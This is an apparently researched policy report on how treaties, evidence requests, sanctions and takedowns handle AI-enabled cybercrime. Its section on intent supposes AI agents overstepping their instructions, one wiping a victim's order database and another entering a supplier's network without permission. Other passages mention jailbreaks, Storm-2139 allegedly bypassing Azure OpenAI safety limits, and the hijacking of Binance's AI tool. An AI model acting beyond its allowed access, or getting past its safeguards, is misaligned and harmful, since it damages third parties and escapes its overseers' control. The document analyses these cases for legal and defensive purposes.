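Article 13 of the UN Convention, in the text reproduced by the Council of the European Union, repeats both methods from Article 8 and adds a third, "deception as to factual circumstances" through a computer system. The deception must cause a person to do something they would not otherwise have done. The identity of the people on the call was a factual circumstance, the call ran through a computer system, and the employee would not have paid without it. If the fraudsters acted to enrich themselves, Article 13 covers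 the whole scheme.

The difference matters most for extradition. The Budapest Convention's duty to help with evidence would cover the call's connection records whether or not Article 8 applied, but its extradition article covers only offences the convention itself defines. If two countries have no other extradition treaty and read Article 8 narrowly, the convention gives them no basis for extraditing a deepfake caller and no duty to consider prosecuting the caller at home. The UN Convention would provide both the basis and the duty once it takes effect.

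Neither treaty bound China at the time of the Arup case, but the Hong Kong police didn't need one to identify a crime. They classified the case as obtaining property by deception, an offence that applies whether the deception is by video call or by letter. The police had still made no arrests when Arup came forward as the victim in May 2024.

If Arup had let an AI agent approve its payments, and the fraudsters had used false instructions to get a payment approved, Article 8 would fit much better. False data would have made a computer send money to the wrong people, without any employee being deceived.

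### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Every offence in the Budapest Convention requires intent, and the drafters left each country to decide what intent means. A person's intent is harder to judge when they use an AI agent, because the agent chooses many of its own steps.

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to copy a shop's customer records and remove any traces, and the agent wipes the shop's order database while cleaning up. Something similar happened to one victim of the retail campaign. The criminal clearly intended the break-in and the theft. Under some legal systems, he also intended the destruction if he saw it as a real possibility and accepted it. Under others, he must have wanted it or been almost certain it would happen. He would probably go to prison in either place, but for different crimes and perhaps for a different length of time.

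The case is harder when the user is honest. A company might tell an agent to test the security of its own website, and the agent might follow a connection into a supplier's network without permission. Because nobody intended the agent to enter that network, neither treaty requires any country to treat the entry as a crime.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Questionnaire concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2025), written for a committee on crime policy, calls the problem of autonomous systems a "negligence dilemma". Its examples include a self-driving car that fails to recognise a sled crossing the road and trading software that accidentally manipulates a market. Governments could agree on how careless a user must be to commit a crime, or they could exempt some users from criminal liability while still letting victims sue. The first option might make people supervise their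 agents more closely, but it could also criminalise people who misjudged a product they barely understood.

Some users are neither clearly criminal nor clearly honest. One might give an AI agent some money, tell it to make more, and not ask how. If the agent then defrauds people, the user can say he never intended that. A prosecutor would look for signs that he knew, such as complaints from victims that he read and ignored. The agent's logs could help convict him, so he has a reason not to keep them.

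Charging a company may not solve the problem. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention makes a company liable for poor supervision only if this allowed a human working under the company's authority to commit the offence. The UN Convention has a looser rule that requires countries to make companies liable for taking part in the offences it defines, but those offences still require intent.

*The UN cybercrime treaty and AI* (Marotta and Madnick, 2025) argues that the traditional requirement of a guilty act and a guilty mind no longer works well, because agency can be spread across people and machines. That may become true, but in the AI-run attacks reported so far, someone set up the operation or chose the victims, and that person's intent was rarely in doubt.

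### Selling criminal AI tools

*AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes Xanthorox, an AI system for cybercriminals that purportedly runs on private servers controlled by its developer. If so, it would be harder to trace and shut down than a misused commercial model. The claim deserves some suspicion because the developer is selling the system.

The treaties' ban on selling hacking tools covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for that purpose. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the drafters considered limiting the ban to tools made exclusively for crime, but settled on "primarily" because the narrower rule would have been too hard to prove and a ban on every tool a criminal might use would have caught legitimate software. The wording normally excludes tools with both lawful and criminal uses. The ban would probably cover Xanthorox if it does what its developer advertises.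 It would not cover Claude Code or Codex, the commercial agents used in Addis Ababa. Someone who retrained an open-weight model to attack networks could be liable for the adapted version, but the company that released the original could not.

In both treaties, the rule covers only tools meant for breaking into systems, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems. It doesn't cover tools meant only for fraud, which matters for scam centres. A program made only to put a stranger's face on a scammer during video calls therefore falls outside the rule. Prosecutors could still accuse the seller of helping with the fraud, but they would have to show that he intended his customers to commit it, which is hard if he never asks what his customers do.

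It is also unclear how the rule applies to jailbreaks, which Maras describes as disabling software's default limits. Criminals jailbreak commercial AI models, often with only a carefully worded request. A seller of such requests could argue that ordinary English text isn't a program. A prosecutor could reply that it functions as one because it makes a computer do something. Stolen keys to AI services are a much simpler case because they fall under the ban on selling passwords.

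The Council of Europe questionnaire asks governments whether they need a new offence for "Dark AI", meaning systems built for malicious purposes. The concern is that one program running continuously could replace a whole criminal organisation. The proposed definition includes AI built to facilitate any crime, so it would cover the face-swapping program. The questionnaire also raises the possibility of exempting technology with both lawful and criminal uses, since a broad offence could discourage legitimate development. Researchers who build attack tools to test defences would have good reason to want an explicit exemption.

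### Crimes in only one of two countries

A new offence can make extradition harder. Suppose country A bans the sale of AI made for fraud, country C does not, and the seller lives in C. If C has no other law against what the seller did, A's request fails for lack of dual criminality. If A's prosecutors can prove that he helped his customers commit fraud, they would do better to charge him with that, because C almost certainly punishes it.

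Longer sentences for crimes committed with AI cause less trouble. If country A punishes fraud more severely when the offender uses a deepfake, the underlying conduct is still fraud in both countries, so the request can go ahead. The Council of Europe also asks governments about this option.

Some mismatches come from the treaties themselves. Both let countries limit the offence of illegal access to cases where the intruder got past a security measure. If an AI agent finds an unprotected database and copies it, that may be illegal access in A but not in C.

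### Testing the UN Convention on 70 incidents

Marotta and Madnick tried to measure how well the UN Convention covers real cases. They took more than 70 incidents between 2023 and 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and sorted them by type. They then gave each type up to three points on each of four criteria: how common it was, how well the treaty's articles covered it, how many countries it affected, and how complex its problems were. They called a total of nine or more out of 12 "highly effective".

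| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Treaty coverage (out of 3) | Total (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake and synthetic media scams | 33% | 2 | 10 |
| AI-generated impersonation and fraud | 18% | 2 | 8 |
| Malicious use of AI tools | 11% | 2 | 8 |
| Phishing and stolen credentials | 9% | 2 | 6 |
| Misuse of facial recognition | 9% | 2 | 6 |
| Harmful AI outputs | 9% | 1 | 5 |
| Child abuse material and sextortion | 6% | 3 | 10 |

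The totals don't measure the treaty's effectiveness, because they also rise when a crime becomes more common. Only the coverage score is about the treaty, while the other three describe the crimes. Deepfake scams and phishing have the same coverage score, but the total for deepfake scams is four points higher because they are more common and more complicated.

The scoring also has smaller errors. Under their own rules, the researchers should have given harmful outputs one point for being rare, but they gave two. They gave child abuse material full marks for affecting at least 12 countries, although their map of incidents names only three, plus a catch-all category for other places.

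The coverage scores are more useful, but they are the researchers' own judgements, and the reasoning behind the most important one is incomplete. Marotta and Madnick correctly say that Article 13 applies to deepfake fraud, but they summarise it as covering only manipulated data and interference with systems. It also covers deception, which fits the Arup case best, so the treaty supports their conclusion better than their summary does.

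Most of the gaps identified in the study fall outside the treaty's purpose. The category with the weakest coverage, harmful outputs, includes chatbots that encouraged self-harm or gave false medical advice. The facial recognition category includes wrongful arrests after software misidentified someone. These harms are serious, but they are usually matters of product safety or police conduct, which a treaty on hacking and fraud could hardly cover. The sample also ends before the AI-run intrusions of 2026, so it can't show how the treaty would apply to the AI agents that raise the hardest questions about intent.

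Some of their practical complaints are stronger. They point out that countries have no shared standards for examining AI evidence, and that poorer countries often lack people who can do it. They recommend adding annexes on AI to the treaty or publishing guidance on how to interpret it.

### New offences or new guidance

The Cybercrime Convention Committee decided in December 2024 to study AI. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the study's questions, including which offences people can commit with or against AI systems, what problems arise over intent, liability and negligence, and whether existing treaties leave gaps. The group is also looking at how police can use AI to gather evidence and work with other countries.

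In June 2026 the committee extended the group's mandate to the end of October and asked to receive the final study at its meeting on 12 and 13 October. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) gives guidance notes and collections of good practice as examples of what the group might recommend, but neither would create a new offence.

A guidance note sets out the parties' shared view of what the convention already covers. The Council of Europe's edition of the convention lists notes the committee has issued on networks of hijacked computers, denial-of-service attacks, and phishing and identity theft. Notes are quick to produce and need no ratification. They also avoid the extradition problem that arises when one country creates an offence and others don't.

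The committee has already taken this approach to one kind of AI crime. In June 2026 it issued a joint statement with the committee for a child protection treaty. The Council of Europe's *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026) explains that the existing offences apply to such material even when the child shown doesn't exist. This was a fairly easy case because the Budapest Convention already mentions realistic images. However, the convention also lets countries opt out of that part, and a joint statement can't change their choice.

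A more basic limit on guidance is that courts try defendants under national law, not the treaty. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights also forbids convicting anyone of something that was not a crime when they did it. If a country's only fraud law copied the treaty's Article 8 and a judge read it narrowly, a guidance note could not justify convicting a deepfake caller. In practice, most countries also have an ordinary fraud law.

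The case for new offences is strongest where existing law leaves a gap, as with tools sold for fraud and perhaps with recklessly released agents. It is weak for an offence such as "fraud using AI", since the offender is already guilty of fraud. In its questionnaire, the Council of Europe also asks governments whether they want a convention on AI and crime, modelled on Budapest. Such a convention could take many years, judging by the slow ratification of the Second Protocol. A government worried about cases like Arup's could act much sooner by checking that its fraud law covers lies told to a person through a computer.

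## Can investigators get evidence from AI companies?

Prosecutors must prove who gave the AI its instructions, and the company that runs the model may have the proof. Claude and ChatGPT belong to American companies, so if a hacker in Moscow uses one of them, an American court can order the company to hand over his conversations, even if Russia refuses to search his flat. Those conversations can support an indictment, and an arrest if he travels abroad, though the order alone won't bring him to trial.

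### What the companies keep

OpenAI divides its records into non-content data and content data. Non-content data includes a user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history. Content data is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. A company may also have the IP addresses the user logged in from.

A payment or a network address can tie an account to a person, unless the card was stolen or the address belongs to a relay. Chats with the AI are better evidence of intent. If an AI agent wiped a victim's database, for example, the prompts may show whether its user asked for that. Prosecutors already use chats this way. ABC17 News reports that the evidence against Jonathan Rinderknecht, accused of starting what became the Palisades Fire in California, included a question to ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. The question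 suggests he was worried about blame, but it doesn't prove he set a fire on purpose.

How long an AI company keeps a conversation depends mostly on the user. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then normally erases it within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for Claude, except that Anthropic may keep a chat for up to two years if automated systems flag it as breaking the rules.

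OpenAI offers "zero data retention" to eligible companies that connect their own software to its models. Under this arrangement, it doesn't keep their prompts or the responses after processing a request, so it has no record of those conversations to give investigators.

### Emergencies and warrants

Emergency requests are the fastest way for investigators to get data, and they need no court order. OpenAI may give data to police if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it (OpenAI, 2026). The police must explain why they have no time to go to court. An attack on a hospital's computers might qualify, but the theft of card numbers would not. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, but it doesn't explain what happened to the other nine.

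The next fastest route is usually an order from a court in the company's own country. In the United States, OpenAI accepts a subpoena for non-content data but requires a search warrant or its equivalent for conversations. Whether American law requires a warrant is unsettled. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, lawyers at a 2026 conference thought it probably did, but conceded that a court could read the outdated definitions in the Stored Communications Act, the main statute on such records, differently.

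The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public in October 2025. According to Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the administrator of several websites for child abuse images told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and shared some of its answers. The government then obtained a warrant for the account behind those exchanges, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. The case shows that investigators can obtain such data with a warrant, although they did not need it to identify this suspect, according to Cyber Security News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*.

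The method could work well against hackers who use AI agents. Police who obtain session logs like those from the Addis Ababa case could ask the AI company which account sent the exact prompts in them, even if they didn't have a suspect's name.

Police can sometimes get the evidence from the suspect instead of the AI company. When agents searched the home of Heppner, a fraud suspect, they found reports on possible defence strategies that he had prepared with Claude. The court held that lawyer-client privilege did not protect the reports, according to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026). In a safe haven, nobody will search the suspect's home, so the company's copy may be the only one foreign police can get.

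Investigators also have to keep the request secret. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. A suspect who learns that the FBI has asked for his chats is unlikely to travel to a country where he could be arrested, so investigators who hope to catch him abroad need a court to order the company not to tell him.

### Requests from other countries

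Police outside the United States can sometimes request evidence from OpenAI directly. OpenAI may comply with an order that would bind a company in the requesting country, as long as disclosure is also consistent with American law. Otherwise, police need to request the evidence through an agreement between governments.

The quickest agreements are those made under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets police in partner countries send orders for evidence of serious crimes directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. A British detective investigating a deepfake investment fraud could use the British agreement if the suspect were in Cambodia, but not if he were in the United States, because it doesn't let Britain target people there.

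The European Union's own system, the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Authorities in one country can send an order to a company's office or legal representative in another, and the company must produce the data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also order the company to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to HaystackID, a firm that handles electronic evidence. Authorities can obtain conversations and connection records only if the crime meets a threshold of seriousness.

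These deadlines are much shorter than before. The European Commission estimates that getting data through mutual legal assistance takes about ten months on average, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. An older EU procedure, the European Investigation Order, takes up to 120 days.

It is unclear whether the EU e-Evidence Regulation covers chatbots. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it applies to services that help users communicate and to those for which storing or processing data is a defining component. A chatbot that saves its users' conversations seems to fit the second category, though a company could argue that the storage is incidental. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other countries on the regulation's first day.

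The user's location may also make evidence harder to get. OpenAI serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company and most others through an American one. A French prosecutor seeking the chats of a suspect in Spain would deal with the Irish company. If the suspect lived in Ethiopia, the account would be with the American company, which American law generally bars from giving conversations to a foreign government without an agreement. The regulation may therefore be least effective for suspects in the countries where European police most need it.

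Most of the world still depends on mutual legal assistance, because the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, which would allow direct orders for customer details, isn't in force. These requests take ten months on average. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days at the police's request and extend that by another 90, so the preservation would end about four months before the average request arrived. If the suspect had deleted his chats in the meantime, OpenAI might have erased them. Foreign police can avoid the delay if the suspect also has American victims, because American police can then open their own case and get a warrant.

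### How often police ask

Both companies publish counts of the government requests they receive.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

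The latest figures, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, show 794 requests in six months, about eleven times as many as in the second half of 2024. Police are clearly learning to ask AI companies for evidence, but the counts don't show how many requests concerned cybercrime or came from abroad. They also exclude American national security requests, which the companies report separately in broad ranges.

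Investigators' requests to AI companies for data often fail. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content, such as conversations, and 65% of non-content requests. Anthropic answered both of its content requests but only seven of its 20 non-content requests. Judges approve warrants for content before companies see them, which may be why those requests succeed more often.

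AI companies find far more misuse than police ask about. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while government requests for data covered 63 accounts in the previous six months. Many of the bans probably didn't involve crime, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude in countries where it isn't offered. But police will rarely hear about the banned users who did commit crimes unless the company tells them.

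Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they share evidence of crimes with authorities. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" about the operations described in its September 2026 threat report, but it publishes no count of referrals for fraud or hacking. American law requires companies to report child abuse material, and Anthropic does publish a count of those reports, which was 15,079 in the first half of 2026.

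Banning a user without referring the case to law enforcement has limited value. The ban interrupts his activity, but he can open another account, and he now knows that someone has noticed him.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

A company can also sue offenders itself. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, entered AI services with customers' login credentials it had found exposed online. The group then allegedly bypassed the safety limits and resold access, with instructions for making illicit content, including sexual images of celebrities.

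Microsoft could sue people whose names it didn't know, and the court could act without having any of them in custody. The court's order let Microsoft seize a website central to the business. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group speculated online about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed one another.

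In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad. Microsoft was able to take down a website even though the United States has no extradition treaty with Iran.

The suit seems to have achieved less against the people in the group. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* listed the seized domains but no arrest, conviction or judgment. Microsoft calls the group's reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent. The group's quarrels show that the seizure hurt it, but not that its customers failed to find another seller.

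Two of Microsoft's other cases were followed by arrests or prison sentences. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 domains from Fake ONNX, which sold kits for stealing passwords. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison. Nigeria arrested people linked to a similar service, RaccoonO365, three months after Microsoft seized its domains. In both cases, the offenders lived in countries whose police were willing to act. A civil suit can give such police a well-documented case, but the police still have to make the arrests.

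It also lets a company accuse people publicly before any criminal court has tested the evidence. For example, a man in Tehran who thought Microsoft had misidentified him would have to hire a lawyer in Virginia to contest the accusation.

### When the records lead nowhere

When someone commits a crime with a stolen key, the AI company's account records lead police to the key's owner, and reselling keys makes the offender harder to identify. A tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay service that ran on stolen Azure keys and had more than 3,500 users. Police would need the relay's own logs, if it kept any, to tell those users apart.

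The company that runs a model may not know who is using it, even when the user pays for a legitimate service. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. If one of those customers were a criminal, Anthropic would have his prompts but no record of who he was. Police would have to ask the Chinese company for his name, probably through the Chinese government, which could refuse.

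Investigators would struggle to get evidence from any AI company in a country that won't cooperate. Getting it from a service built for criminals, such as Xanthorox, is even harder because the developer has no reason to keep logs or answer police requests.

If a criminal uses an open-weight model, there may be no AI company to ask for evidence. If he runs the model on a rented server, the hosting company may know who paid for it, but the prompts exist only if he saved them. If he runs it on his own computer, police have to seize the computer, and for that they need help from the same government that wouldn't arrest him. Many of the criminals whose logs Cisco Talos found don't yet take this precaution, but they are a careless group and may not be typical.

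### Privacy and wider retention

AI companies could help police by keeping more data. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that companies must look at many requests together to detect some misuse, such as an extortion campaign or an attempt to defeat safeguards by sending hundreds of versions of one prompt.

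Many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health care providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with their privacy obligations. In September Anthropic relaxed the rule for eligible customers, who can now use its Fable models with zero retention. A new system will eventually store the records in the customer's own cloud account. The 30-day rule still applies to other customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which automated checks send OpenAI only the category and severity of suspected misuse.

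These systems would leave the conversations with the customer, so police would have to ask the customer for them. That should work if a hacker has stolen a company's key, because the company is a victim and will usually want to help, but it won't work if the customer is the criminal.

Pfefferkorn's main worry in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) is that police will demand whatever data a company stores. She points to geofence warrants, which demand data on everyone who was near a given place at a given time. After Google began to comply with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, and it eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. The AI equivalent would be a warrant for everyone who entered a particular prompt. A search for people who had asked how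 ransomware encrypts files would include students and security staff along with any criminals. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify specific accounts, which should rule out such a warrant, but the company can change that policy.

Keeping everyone's chats for longer would also do little against careful criminals, who can switch to open-weight models. Less careful ones already leave plenty of evidence, and Anthropic can keep their flagged chats for two years. It would help more to let police preserve a named suspect's data until a foreign request is completed, since preservation can end after 180 days while a request can take ten months. This wouldn't require keeping other users' chats for longer.

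Reporting accounts to police raises a similar problem of scale. If Anthropic had reported every account it banned in the first half of 2026, it would have sent about 63,000 reports a day. Some would have been wrong, since Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the bans on appeal.

Reports limited to cases with identifiable victims would be more useful. A company that saw one account attack 27 online shops could tell police that the cases were connected, which each shop's local police would not know on their own. But the company would have to choose carefully whom to tell, because a report to the suspect's own police could reach an official who protects him.

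## What can governments do when they cannot arrest the offender?

A government that can't arrest a hacker can still make his crimes harder to commit or less profitable. It can charge him publicly, forbid its citizens to deal with him, seize his servers, take back the money he stole, or prosecute people who help him from other countries. His own government can't block any of this as long as the servers, the money and the helpers are outside his country.

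Hakmeh and colleagues assessed how well such measures worked against hackers who serve Russia or whom it tolerates, mostly between 2022 and 2024. They found short-term gains but no lasting damage to the hackers' overall abilities. Gangs that lost their servers moved to new hosting companies and registered new web addresses, and members of gangs that had been broken up joined others.

### Charges without an arrest

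Publishing an indictment warns the suspect not to travel, so prosecutors may wait until they have given up hope of catching him abroad. Publication then shows police in other countries what evidence the case needs and confines the suspect to places that won't extradite him, since he risks arrest if he leaves. Police in South Korea and Italy, for example, have arrested Russians linked to the Phobos ransomware.

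Being confined to their own country is a mild penalty for offenders who are content to stay there. In 2024 the United States charged Amin Stigal, a Russian, with helping the GRU attack Ukrainian government computers before the full-scale invasion. He was still free when Hakmeh and colleagues published their paper in March 2026. In October 2024 a Ukrainian court sentenced two members of an FSB-backed hacking group in their absence for more than 5,000 attacks, but Ukraine can't make them serve the sentence.

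### Sanctions

Sanctions freeze whatever a hacker owns in the country that imposes them and usually ban him from entering it, but many Russian hackers own little in the West. Hakmeh and colleagues think the main value of current sanctions may be the signal they send, but concede that nobody knows whether a signal alone deters anyone.

Sanctions can put more pressure on a hacker through the people the hacker deals with. Once the United States has sanctioned a gang, American victims who pay its ransom and exchanges that handle the money risk penalties. Evil Corp, a Russian gang that the United States sanctioned in December 2019, responded by repeatedly changing the name of its ransomware. Some members later used another gang's software, so victims did not know whom they were paying.

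The sanctions hindered Evil Corp but did not stop it. In June 2026, police were still removing malware associated with the gang from 15,000 websites (Palmer, 2026, *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*).

Hakmeh and colleagues want governments to sanction more of the companies that supply hackers. Canada first sanctioned such companies in November 2025, targeting firms that provided digital infrastructure for Russian operations against Ukraine. A hosting company with customers and equipment abroad has more to lose from sanctions than a hacker who keeps his savings in Moscow.

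### What happened to LockBit

LockBit, a Russia-based gang, rented its ransomware to nearly 200 affiliates, who broke into companies and kept most of each ransom. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports more than 2,500 victims between 2020 and 2024 and over $500 million in ransoms.

In February 2024 the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and police from other countries seized the LockBit gang's control panels, its source code and the website where it published stolen data. They then used the website to expose affiliates to whom LockBit had promised anonymity, which gave affiliates a reason to leave. They also used it to reveal that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete, which gave victims a reason not to pay.

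LockBit had a new website within five days. In May 2024 American, British and Australian authorities named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also indicted him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. The NCA said at the time that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. Police have had more success arresting LockBit members outside Russia. Israel arrested an alleged developer, Rostislav Panev, and extradited him to the United States in March 2025.

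The gang is still attacking companies, so SC Media's word "dismantled" is too strong. RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page that tracks the latest version of the gang's website, listed 336 posts by 22 August 2026, 18 of them from the previous 30 days. Between 2020 and 2024 the gang had more than 2,500 victims, or roughly 50 a month. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a gang normally doesn't post victims who pay quickly and may post some it never attacked.

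Other gangs are now much bigger than LockBit. The most active, The Gentlemen, was responsible for 300 attacks in three months, according to *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (Palmer, 2026). But LockBit remains dangerous in some countries. The monitoring group ransomNews counted 148 ransomware claims in Italy in the first half of 2026. LockBit made 21 of them, tied for the most of any gang.

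LockBit replaced its website within days of the seizure but hadn't regained its old position two and a half years later. Servers are cheap to replace, but affiliates who have seen their details on a police website may be reluctant to come back. The sanctions and the indictment came soon after the seizure, so it's hard to separate their effects.

Ransomware remained common after LockBit's attacks declined. The security company NCC Group counted 749 incidents worldwide in May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026). Some affiliates who left LockBit probably joined other ransomware groups.

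### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targets suppliers that many gangs share. A ransomware gang may buy access to a company from someone who used a loader, a program that gets onto a computer and then installs other malware. It may also buy passwords collected by an infostealer, which copies saved logins from infected computers. Shutting down one supplier can therefore disrupt several gangs at once.

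The table shows three of the operation's rounds.

| Round | Servers | Domains | Money and stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 300 | 650 | €3.5 million in cryptocurrency seized |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted; 27 million logins recovered |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | logins of 6.4 million victims found |

Riehle (2025), in the law journal eucrim, gives the figures for May 2025. *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) gives those for June 2026, and *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) gives those for November.

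In the May 2025 round, authorities also issued 20 international arrest warrants. Germany put 18 suspects, including the alleged Trickbot leader Vitaly Kovalev, on the EU's most-wanted list, according to Paganini's *Operation ENDGAME disrupted global ransomware infrastructure*. The November 2026 round focused on equipment and data. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced no arrests, according to VPNLab's *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC* (2026).

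Some of the malware soon came back. Europol's *Operation ENDGAME strikes again* (2025) reports that the May 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that had appeared since the first round a year earlier. One of the programs police hit that month was Qakbot, whose network an FBI operation had already taken down in August 2023.

StealC, an infostealer, may have recovered faster still. In June 2026 police and companies seized nearly 200 servers that belonged to StealC and another program, Amadey (Poireault, 2026, *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*). In November they took down another 102 StealC servers. If criminals set those up after June, they replaced a large part of the network in under five months. But police may have missed them the first time, and public accounts don't show which happened.

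Endgame helps victims even when the malware returns. Police are passing the stolen logins to services such as Have I Been Pwned, so people can check whether theirs were stolen and change their passwords. *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the partners cleaned 681 websites that had been spreading Gootloader, a loader hidden in fake legal documents. The US Justice Department links Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and losses of about $28.8 million since 2018.

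### How long does a takedown last?

To find out whether seizing servers reduced crime, researchers need to count attacks before and after the seizures, because the number of servers seized only measures what police did. Researchers have done this best for booters, which are websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee, so their customers need no technical skill.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) measured how the takedown affected attack traffic in *DDoS Hide & Seek*. They bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like, then searched for it in five months of data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter was soon back under a new web address.

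Police in several countries began a much larger operation in December 2022. They seized booter sites in two waves and set up fake ones, partly to make customers afraid that any booter might belong to the police. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) combines millions of attack records with data on web traffic, visits to the seized sites and chats among users. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%. The second had little effect, and all the attack data suggest that the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

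A six-week drop still helps the schools and game servers that booter customers often attack. But police would have to repeat a takedown eight or nine times a year to keep attacks down, and the second wave suggests that repeated takedowns work less well. The effects may last longer against ransomware, because an affiliate has to trust his supplier with his identity and a share of large ransoms, while a teenager who loses one booter can find another in minutes. LockBit's long decline fits that explanation, though it is only one gang.

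Ransom payments give some idea of how the LockBit takedown affected the whole ransomware business. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that payments fell 35%, from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, the year of the takedown. The timing makes this fall hard to attribute to the takedown alone. Payments in the first half of 2024 were slightly higher than a year earlier, partly because of one record ransom of about $75 million, and the whole fall came in the second half. Another large gang, BlackCat, also shut down in March 2024, apparently after cheating an affiliate out of his share of a $22 million ransom. Better backups and a growing refusal to pay may also have contributed. The takedown probably explains part of the fall, but these figures can't show how much.

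Hakmeh and colleagues also see some evidence that ransomware activity fell significantly after operations against gangs' servers and finances. They argue that governments lose these gains because they act case by case, with police, sanctions officials and diplomats each following their own timetable. They want allies to charge a gang and sanction its suppliers at the same time. That seems sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether the gains from a coordinated campaign last longer than those from separate operations.

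### The Binance theft

North Korea is the hardest case because its hackers work for the state, and the country is already under such heavy sanctions that other governments have little left to threaten it with. Those governments can realistically go after only the hackers' money and the people who help them.

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* puts the loss at $6.7 billion and reports that the theft took roughly 20 minutes. Within days, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI attributed the theft to a hacking campaign known as TraderTraitor.

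The hackers had prepared for months. They invited an employee to a fake job interview and got in through the employee's device. Futurism reported that they also hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

The FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen funds and asked companies to block transactions connected with them. Blocking works because criminals eventually have to use someone else's service to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An exchange can lock a customer's account, and the companies that issue some dollar-linked coins can freeze those coins in anyone's wallet. Nobody can freeze ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, this way, which may be why the hackers converted most of what they stole into it. They made thousands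 of seemingly automated transactions in the first few days, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

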